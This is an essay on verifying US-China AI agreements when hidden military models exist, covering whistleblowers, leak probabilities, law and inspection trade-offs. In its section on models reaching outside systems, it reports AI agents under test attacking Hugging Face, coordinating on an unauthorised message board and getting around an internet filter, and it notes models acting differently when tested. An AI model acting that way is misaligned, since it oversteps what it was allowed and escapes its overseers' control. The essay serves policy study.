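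Such tips could help find untraced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that roughly a million of the 20.2 million produced can't be traced to an owner. It recommends whistleblower programmes to complement other ways of finding hidden data centres.

Interviews can reveal a violation even if no interviewee means to disclose it. Inspectors might ask ten engineers separately what a cluster was doing in a certain week and compare the answers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview facility staff. The paper suggests that the interviewee's own government might oversee the conversation to prevent misconduct. But that would make it harder for the interviewee to speak freely.

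Better lie detectors would make interviews more useful, and Scher favours sponsoring research into them. The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) require polygraph tests for all their staff, though scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher thinks even a weak sign of lying could prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues recommend against developing the technology because governments could abuse it.

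National intelligence services can recruit agents, intercept communications and break into computers without the inspected state's cooperation. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each has an interest in catching the other. However, a rival can exaggerate its findings, or withhold them to protect a source. Exiles and intelligence services exposed Iran's main hidden enrichment sites before inspectors did, but inspectors then had to confirm what was there.

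AI research gives spies less to find than nuclear work does. According to Scher, data centres and chips are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint. He cites an analysis which found that developers had worked out about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. Scher considers clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". Testing ideas at full scale takes far more chips than that, but running a finished model does not.

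Intelligence services could still watch who is hiring AI researchers or renting chips. Scher also suggests sting operations, in which an agent pretends to recruit for a secret project and sees who accepts. These methods work better against a company or a group of researchers than against a defence ministry, which can staff a project with people it already employs.

### How many people would have to keep quiet?

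Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three earlier models:

| Model | Core contributors | All named contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies defined "contributor" differently, and the GPT-4 figures leave out staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computing. The lists probably also omit most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. More people could therefore have reported a violation than the lists include.

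These figures date from 2023 and 2024, when AI did much less of the work of building AI. By November 2026, other models were helping to supervise the training of GPT-6.2 Astra. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how few people could now build a leading model. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and possibly all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Baker and colleagues think some people would remain even then to manage and oversee the work and to build and repair data centres.

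The chance of a leak also depends on what the state wants to hide. Even if AI becomes very good at programming, a secret data centre with 100,000 chips would still need builders, electricians and suppliers, probably hundreds of people in all. A ministry that copies an existing model and trains it further on a few racks might need only 20 or 30, though this is a guess. Such a small project is already the hardest to find by counting chips or measuring power, and it also has the fewest people who could talk.

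Baker and colleagues mention one way automation might help. States could require developers to train AI engineers, meaning models that do engineering work, to refuse to take part in violations and to report them. A state could remove this training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation and could report it themselves.

### What are the odds that someone talks?

Suppose each insider has the same chance p of disclosing the secret in a given year, and that each decides independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n insiders does so follows the same formula as the sampling of job records:

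$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If p is 0.5%, a project with 300 insiders has about a 78% chance of exposure in a year, and one with 30 has about a 14% chance. Over five years the smaller project's chance rises to about 53%.

The 0.5% is invented and probably too high. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated such rates from real scandals to test conspiracy theories. He estimated a minimum of about 0.0004% per person per year for the NSA's mass surveillance of the internet, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, and 0.0245% for faulty forensic work at the FBI, which one of its own scientists exposed. With 300 insiders, the chance of exposure in a year would be about 7% at the FBI rate and about 0.1% at the NSA rate.

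Grimes deliberately chose assumptions that produce low leak rates. He counted all 30,000 NSA employees as insiders, though far fewer knew about the surveillance. If only 300 had known, his method would give a rate 100 times as high, about 0.04%. But he could only study secrets that came out. Secrets that are still kept would lower the average, and nobody knows how many there are.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because the same security service vets everyone on a secret project and the same rules and threats apply to all of them. Suppose a project is equally likely to be strict, with p at 0.1%, or lax, with p at 0.9%, and the verifier doesn't know which. The average p is still 0.5%, but the chance that at least one of 300 people talks falls from 78% to about 60%. If the project is strict, the chance is only 26%.

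A state can also keep most of its staff from learning enough to report anything. An electrician may know that a building uses a lot of power without knowing why. Biopreparat had tens of thousands of staff, yet it hid its scale from other countries for about 15 years.

Fear and loyalty keep many of the others quiet. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 well-known whistleblowers from 15 industries. Employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of them, and at least four received death threats. Fear of retaliation had discouraged at least 43% from speaking out, and social pressure at least 47%. Some figures are ranges or minimums because information was missing for some cases. At least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, so a verifier may hear less from the staff of a military project if they believe that secrecy protects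 their country.

*Suspicious conspiracy theories* explains that the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" when its members have much to gain and little to lose by revealing it. A verifier can try to increase what insiders gain and reduce what they lose. The SEC, the American financial regulator, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. This would be hard to copy for a hidden military model, because nobody can fine a defence ministry in the same way. A fixed reward might work better, and Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

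Rewards also attract bad tips. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and complaints and paid 47 whistleblowers. A verifier would also face the risk that a rival government plants false tips to get inspectors into a sensitive building.

Even successful whistleblowing can take a long time. In the 19 cases where Beri and Baker could date ongoing wrongdoing, it lasted a median of three years. Yet at least two-thirds of all the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, so much of the delay seems to come from waiting for the right person to find out and from superiors ignoring reports. Three years before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-4 was only six months old, so a state could gain a great deal from keeping a secret that long.

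The sample probably makes whistleblowing look more effective than it is, because it contains only people who got their information out, most of them famous.

### Does the law protect them?

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after media coverage and that the law gave him little protection. American law has improved somewhat since, but mainly for people who report to American authorities.

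California's SB 53 has applied since the start of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. The law's whistleblower section, available on FindLaw, forbids large AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. These employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company who have authority over them or the power to investigate.

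Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, or whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law protects employees in every industry who report a violation of the law to a government agency, but does not protect contractors. A contractor's technician who notices an undeclared cluster might therefore have no protection under that law.

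The AI industry has no equivalent federal law. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would entitle employees and independent contractors to reinstatement, double back pay and compensation if an employer punished them for reporting an AI danger or a violation of federal law. Congress had not passed it by August 2026. Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a House discussion draft, would also protect against retaliation.

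The Senate bill would do little to help expose a hidden military model. It protects only "lawful" disclosures and doesn't mention classified information, so it wouldn't legalise revealing a secret programme to someone without clearance. It lists regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, Congress and certain colleagues as recipients, but no foreign government or international body. It defines an employer as a person or entity "engaged in commerce", which probably leaves out the Pentagon itself.

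Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, found further gaps in the bill. It doesn't cover outside evaluators who test a company's models but aren't its employees or contractors, although they may notice that the company has misreported its results. It also doesn't stop an employer from threatening a foreign employee's visa, or protect someone who goes to the press after official channels have failed.

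Gitau and colleagues point to a law that protects whistleblowers employed by federal contractors, though it has an exception for the intelligence agencies. Separate laws let intelligence staff take complaints to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees of Congress. All these channels lead only to the American government. Staff could use them to expose a model that an agency had hidden from Congress, but the channels would not help a foreign verifier if Congress and the president both approved of hiding it.

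An American who told Chinese inspectors about a classified model would risk a long prison sentence, and a Chinese engineer who told American inspectors would be in similar danger. An agreement would therefore need to require each state to legalize narrow reports to the verifier, even about secret work. Such a law could build on the disclosure limits that Baker and colleagues want both sides to agree on. A government with something to hide could still pass the law and quietly make clear to its staff that nobody should use it.

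### What a hidden model might do in public

The effects of an undeclared model can also reveal it. A company or state that uses one may suddenly get better at something, and a verifier could ask how.

Scher's list of verification methods includes testing models for unexplained gains in capability. Suppose a company declares a modest training run with familiar methods, but the model is far better than such a run should produce. The company may have trained it on the outputs of a stronger, undeclared model. Or it may have found a better method, since many new methods come from small experiments. An unexplained gain therefore gives inspectors a reason to ask for training records, but it doesn't prove a violation.

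Scientific results are similarly ambiguous. A research institute that suddenly solved hundreds of old mathematical problems would attract attention, but a state hiding a model could publish a few of the model's discoveries under the names of human scientists, or none at all. An army's gains would be even harder to observe. It might find more flaws in foreign software or plan operations faster, and outsiders might not notice until it used those abilities.

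Information also leaks by accident or through the press, as it did with GPT-6.2 Astra and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Both models belonged to a company with millions of customers and many journalists watching it. A model on a ministry's closed network has no customers whose statistics could reveal it.

### When models reached outside systems

The most striking traces in 2026 came from models that accessed computers they were not supposed to. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026).

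METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Although this activity left plenty of evidence on the developer's side, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after the victim had made it public. A state could therefore break an agreement without knowing it, so even an honest denial would be weak evidence of compliance.

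On 30 July, Anthropic revealed that three of its own models, including an internal one, had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The earliest incident had stayed out of public view for at least three months.

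OpenAI reported two more cases in September. During the summer its agents had probed American government websites, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and reported the incident by 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

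| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI later identified its agents | 3 days after the attack ended |
| Breaches by Anthropic's models | From April | Anthropic | At least 3 months for the earliest |
| Probing of US government sites | Summer | OpenAI | Weeks or months |
| Agent that bypassed an internet filter | 20 September | OpenAI | At most 5 days |

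These cases show that a model outsiders can't use may still affect them, sometimes while the developer is only testing it. They are weaker evidence that a verifier would find an undeclared model, because each time a victim or a developer came forward, and the developers could search their own records. A defence ministry would not want to identify itself, and a victim that detects an intrusion can't easily tell which model carried it out, or whether it was an ordinary hacker instead.

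An agreement could make attribution somewhat easier. After a serious attack, the verifier could ask every operator of a declared model to search its records for matching activity. If no operator found a match, an undeclared model would become a more likely explanation. The search would not prove it, because criminals can run models whose weights are public, and an operator might lie about its records.

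All of this depends on the model acting outside its own network. A ministry could use a model like OpenAI's long-horizon one to analyse intelligence or design its successor, with a small vetted staff and no internet connection. The model wouldn't attack outside companies or publish proofs, so it could go unnoticed for years unless someone who worked with it disclosed it.

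## What is an agreement worth if military and intelligence systems stay closed?

Governments have signed arms agreements for decades without being certain that the other side would keep them. Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Reagan, gave the US Senate a widely used test in 1988, when it was considering the INF Treaty. In his view, verification was good enough if it would reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the cheat any benefit. This standard allows a verifier to miss violations that are too small to matter militarily.

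The IAEA's "significant quantity" of nuclear material serves a similar purpose. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI.

### How much hidden capability would matter?

If an agreement is meant to stop either side from pulling far ahead, the effect of a secret project is most naturally measured in time. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones. A secret Chinese project eight months ahead of China's declared models would therefore take the overall lead, while one two months ahead would not. A secret American project would widen the existing American lead, which China might find just as alarming.

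A model can cross a behavioural red line without giving its owner any lead over rivals, so hidden computing matters for these red lines once there is enough to run one such model.

The second half of Nitze's test is about timing. A verifier detects a violation in time if

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{respond}} < T_{\text{use}}$$

where all three periods are measured from the start of the violation or, for the response, from its detection. T_use is the time the cheat needs to get something useful. A ministry that trains a model on 10,000 H100s needs about 290 days to reach California's threshold. If the verifier notices after 90 days and its government needs 120 days to act (both invented), there are 80 days to spare. But a ministry that copies a finished model may have it working within a day, and no inspection system is that fast. The other side could then only limit the damage, for example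 by fixing software flaws that the model might exploit, and it would have to do much of this work without knowing that the model exists.

An article in War on the Rocks examines when early warning would be worth having. In its example, the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Both would plausibly want this if they expect AI development to continue, if neither expects a small temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. The article accepts that a large enough lead might be decisive, in which case the state that stood to gain it would have a strong reason to hide its work.

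### What a clean year is worth

Evidence that falls short of proof can still change how likely a government thinks cheating is. Suppose the United States believes there is a 20% chance that China is running a forbidden project, and an 80% chance that verification would catch such a project within a year. Both numbers are invented, and China could reason the same way about the United States.

Imagine 100 states in this position. Twenty cheat and 80 are honest. Inspectors catch 16 of the cheats, which leaves 84 states with a clean record, four of them cheating. The chance that a state with a clean record is cheating is therefore 4 in 84, or about 5%. In general, if c is the chance of cheating at the start and q the chance of detecting it,

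$$P(\text{cheating} \mid \text{clean year}) = \frac{c\,(1-q)}{c\,(1-q) + (1-c)}$$

If the verifier had only tested declared models, it would have caught none of the 20, and the chance would still be 20%.

This assumes that inspectors never accuse an honest state. If they wrongly accused 10% of honest states each year, the result for a clean year would hardly change. But an accusation would be weaker evidence of cheating, because inspectors would accuse eight honest states as well as 16 cheats. A government that ended the agreement at the first accusation would be wrong a third of the time.

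The 80% is harder to justify than the rest of the calculation. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If the layers really failed independently, each would need only about a 24% chance of detecting a violation for the six together to reach 80%:

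$$1 - (1 - 0.24)^6 \approx 0.81$$

If all six layers succeeded or failed together, they would have the same 24% chance of detecting cheating as a single layer. A year with no detection would then lower the estimated chance of cheating only from 20% to 16%.

The truth is presumably somewhere between these extremes, but some hidden projects, such as a copied model on a few unregistered racks with 20 vetted staff, could defeat all six layers at once. Suppose half of all possible violations are of this kind and nobody can detect them, while the other half are still detectable 80% of the time. More clean years then help very little:

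| Clean years | Every violation is 80% detectable each year | Half of violations are undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 11.2% |
| Many | Close to 0% | 11.1% |

In the right-hand column, the verifier soon learns all it can from the existing kind of evidence, and only a new kind would bring the figure below 11%. An honest state would also stay under suspicion, however long it complied.

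The 20% isn't fixed either, because a state decides whether to cheat partly on the basis of its chance of getting caught. If it gains G from a successful violation and loses L when exposed, cheating pays only if

$$(1-q)\,G > q\,L$$

If the chance of detection is 80%, cheating is worthwhile only when the gain is more than four times the loss from being caught, but at 24% a gain of about a third of the loss is enough. Good verification can therefore lower the chance of cheating before inspectors have checked anything. This only works if exposure has serious consequences, and Russia kept its banned missile after the United States exposed it.

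### Limit everyone's training, or keep the declared projects strong?

Scher and colleagues want to act before anyone has a model worth hiding. Their draft agreement would cap training runs, track chips, and ban research that brings the world closer to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. States could keep using today's safe applications.

This approach would help greatly against *future* hidden models. A defence ministry can now get a powerful model cheaply by copying one from its own industry. If industry may not train such a model, the ministry has nothing to copy and must secretly train its own on thousands of chips for months. T_use rises from a day to most of a year, which gives the verifier a real chance. The test then works with evidence from chip registers and power meters.

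But a cap doesn't remove the models that exist when states sign. If one of them can already cross a red line, an army may have a copy and could improve it with further training too small for the verifier to notice. Better algorithms would also let a hidden project do more under the same cap. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, but research is much harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but accept that technical progress could weaken it and that the political will is missing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

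The AI Futures Project would instead let both countries keep large declared data centres. It argues that a covert project with under 1% of the world's computing power is dangerous if everyone else has stopped, but much less so if the declared projects have a hundred times as much. The declared projects could use that computing power to study safety, build defences against cyberattacks, and stay far enough ahead that the covert project never becomes decisive. The verifier could then tolerate a larger error in its count of chips.

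Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects that the declared compute could itself be dangerous, because either country could use it for the research it had promised not to do if the agreement broke down. Suppose a state openly runs 40% of the world's compute (an invented figure) and hides 0.75%. Its declared compute is about 53 times its hidden compute, so one week of forbidden training on the declared chips would use as much compute as a year of the secret project.

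A defender of the plan can answer that such a switch would happen in front of inspectors, who might notice within days, and that the other country could then switch too. That prospect provides some deterrence, but a switch by both countries would start a race at full speed, with almost no time to negotiate. Slow connections between small groups of chips, as in the 128-chip proposal, would help because a state would have to rewire its data centres before it could use them for one large training run.

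I think the choice between these plans depends on which failure seems more likely. Someone who worries mostly about a slow secret project should want strong declared projects, while someone who expects the agreement to collapse within a few years should want less compute on both sides. Neither plan prevents a ministry from running a copy of an existing model.

### Steps that need little verification

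Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel" instead. Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI because it considers this necessary for its own security, whatever the other does. The two governments would share information about new threats and ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control.

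Some of this information could help the other side build more capable models as well as safer ones. Sheehan would accept even an adversary using a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. He would not loosen American export controls in exchange for Chinese safety measures, because he doubts that a government would do safety work well as a reluctant concession.

The arrangement is attractive because hidden models don't undermine it. Neither side has promised to declare anything, so a closed military network breaks no commitment. A test that helps a Chinese developer catch a dangerous fault is also useful to Americans, even if they never see the results. Sheehan argues that officials can often tell from a technical discussion whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. He regards this as useful evidence of what it might do, though no guarantee.

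Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adopts Sheehan's idea as the right framework, and ChinaTalk's analysis gives it some indirect support. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow its own AI development without an agreement and lose less of its lead than many people expect, because Chinese developers rely partly on following American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't. A country that can accept the consequences of acting alone needs less proof from its rival. However, one option ChinaTalk considers is for companies to test models longer before release, which would also increase the number of powerful models in internal deployment at any time.

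Parallel steps work best for accidents, which neither government wants. But the owner of a model that finds flaws in the other country's power grid may regard it as a success. An army has no self-interested reason to limit such a model and would be very unlikely to mention it in technical talks. Sheehan admits that his approach may prove insufficient and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. If they had only talked until then, they would have no tested chip registers or network taps to use.

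Dong Ting of Tsinghua University makes a similar argument from the Chinese side. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) writes that governments are wrong to try to build trust before they cooperate, and points out that Cold War arms control relied on satellites, seismic monitoring and inspections because the two sides didn't trust each other. Dong wants American and Chinese scientists to develop shared tests, tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and cryptographic proofs that don't reveal the weights. Verification would have to be continuous, and as adversarial as in arms control, because models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test.

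Shared methods of this kind would be useful under any later agreement, and scientists could develop them without solving the military question. They would strengthen checks on submitted models and on models that run on monitored machines, but a ministry's private copy would produce no record to check.

### When inspection reveals too much

Sceptics of arms control have a more general reason to doubt that armies will open their AI systems. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why states keep paying for arms races that they could avoid with a deal. They argue that an agreement needs inspections that reveal enough to show compliance, but the same inspections may reveal enough to endanger the inspected state. They trace this problem through Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, great-power competition between the world wars,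 and the Cold War.

The argument can be written as a condition. Let t be how much an inspection reveals, t_min the least that would reassure the other side, and t_max the most that the inspected state can safely allow. An agreement is possible only if

$$t_{\min} \le t_{\max}$$

For a limit on missiles, t_min can be quite low. An inspector who counts the warheads on a missile learns whether a country is complying, but little about how to destroy or copy its weapons. For a behavioural red line, the inspector has to find out what a model can do. If an army's model is good at breaking into foreign networks, a thorough test would show the rival which kinds of attack to expect and perhaps which systems the army has studied. The rival could then quickly fix the weaknesses those attacks exploit, and the model would lose much of its value.

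Governments also have reason to keep the location of their military AI secret, because a rival that learns where it runs learns what to bomb or sabotage in a war. If each side is unsure how its AI compares with the other's, inspection might even encourage an attack by showing the stronger side that it has a brief advantage.

Coe and Vaynman explain why arms control is rare, but it does happen. The two superpowers found acceptable inspections for missiles, and engineers can sometimes reduce what an inspection reveals, for example by using a sealed computer that reports only "match" or "no match". In principle, the two sides could have such a computer run an agreed test on a military model and report only whether it passed. Even that result can reveal too much, though. The rival would learn from a "fail" that the army has a model capable of crossing the agreed line, so an army that expects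 to fail will not agree to the test.

This reply is also much stronger for counting chips than for testing what a model can do, and it covers only places that the state has agreed to open. A sealed computer cannot lower t_min for a model the verifier has never heard of, because the verifier would have to look almost everywhere.

### Four ways to treat military systems

Negotiators have roughly four options.

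The agreement could exclude military and intelligence systems, as European law does. This would be the easiest agreement to sign, and it would still cover the models that most people use. A military model would not count as undeclared, because nobody would have to declare it. But the exclusion could grow. A company whose model failed a test might move it to a defence contract, and a ministry might classify an ordinary data centre. Negotiators could limit this by capping the number of chips that each side may keep in excluded facilities, but inspectors would then need a way to count them.

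With managed access, inspectors could enter a closed site under strict rules, solely to count servers and measure power. An agreement could then give each side an allowance of closed compute and assume the worst about how it is used. An allowance of 5,000 H100s may be tolerable under a rule on large training runs, but it would be far too large for most red lines, because those chips could run thousands of agents based on a copied model.

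Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic about data centres but expect severe political difficulties with detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. A drone carries its model with it, and an army won't let a rival examine the drone closely. Managed access therefore suits the buildings where models are trained much better than the places where armies use them.

A state could keep any model it likes but promise not to use it in certain ways. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This promise was possible because it requires no access to models. Both sides have reason to keep it even without inspection, since neither wants a software error to start a nuclear war.

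A rule requiring human approval of attacks is very hard to check. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report on a later US-Chinese understanding, raises the question of whether a person would have to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole. Even if the rule were clear, a signed log would show only that someone pressed a button. An officer who approved 600 targets in an hour would have spent an average of six seconds on each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Limiting how a model is used also does not affect whether it can copy itself or deceive its designers.

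Each side could rely on national technical means, its own satellites, sensors and spies, which don't depend on the other side granting access. But these mostly find large buildings, and an operator can do a lot to limit what observers learn from a building.

An agreement could make these methods more effective. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 prohibited each side from interfering with the other's national technical means or deliberately concealing things from them. An AI agreement might similarly ban underground data centres or covers over cooling equipment. That would help to find 100-megawatt sites, but it wouldn't help much with a few racks in an office. Countries without their own satellites would also have to trust those that have them.

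| Treatment | What the verifier could establish | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Whether declared civilian models comply | All military and intelligence models, and civilian ones moved under that label |
| Managed access | The chips and power at sites the state opens | Which models run there, what they can do, and any site not opened |
| Limits on use alone | Perhaps, after the event, that a person gave formal approval | What the models can do, and whether the approval was a real decision |
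| National technical means | That large facilities exist and roughly how big they are | Small sites, and the models at any site |

An agreement could combine these, for example by counting chips at closed sites, using satellites to look for other large sites and limiting what armies may do with their models. This would cap the amount of secret training, but the finished model would still be in the right-hand column for every measure.

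### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In April 2025, the Trump administration had not yet indicated whether it would continue AI talks with China, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The two governments have since moved towards the kind of arrangement Sheehan recommends.

After Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a government dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Washington had not published a matching statement. The US government published one after the next summit, in Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical apart from Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The two governments set up a dialogue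 on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel to communicate about AI incidents.

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments did not specify what counts as an incident or what one side must tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Both governments would first need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for telling each other about them.

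The channel could matter for hidden models, although it isn't a form of verification. Suppose a secret military model escapes its network and gets into a Chinese or American hospital's computers. Its owner could use the channel to explain that this was an accident, but doing so would reveal that the model exists. If the owner says nothing, the other side may conclude that it is under attack. Governments would probably decide case by case whether to disclose, so a lack of messages wouldn't be evidence that no hidden models exist.

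On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Back in Washington, he called them "joint guardrails". He gave no details of what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports.

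In the most specific result of the talks, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a person involved. He added that this had nothing to do with competition between the two countries (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement covers more than the nuclear promise of 2024, but it too limits only use, and it does not appear in any written statement from the talks. In the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention specific limits on military systems. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*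 (2026), neither side has explained how the understanding will work in practice.

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as the two governments had planned. The presidents discussed AI. But Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on it in Shenzhen, and the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel is uncertain, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying South China Morning Post reporting.

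Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published the joint paper by Shih and colleagues. Its abstract describes three complementary approaches to verification (oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based), with mechanisms that differ in maturity, and recommends research on mechanisms that both countries could trust. The abstract does not mention undeclared models or military systems.
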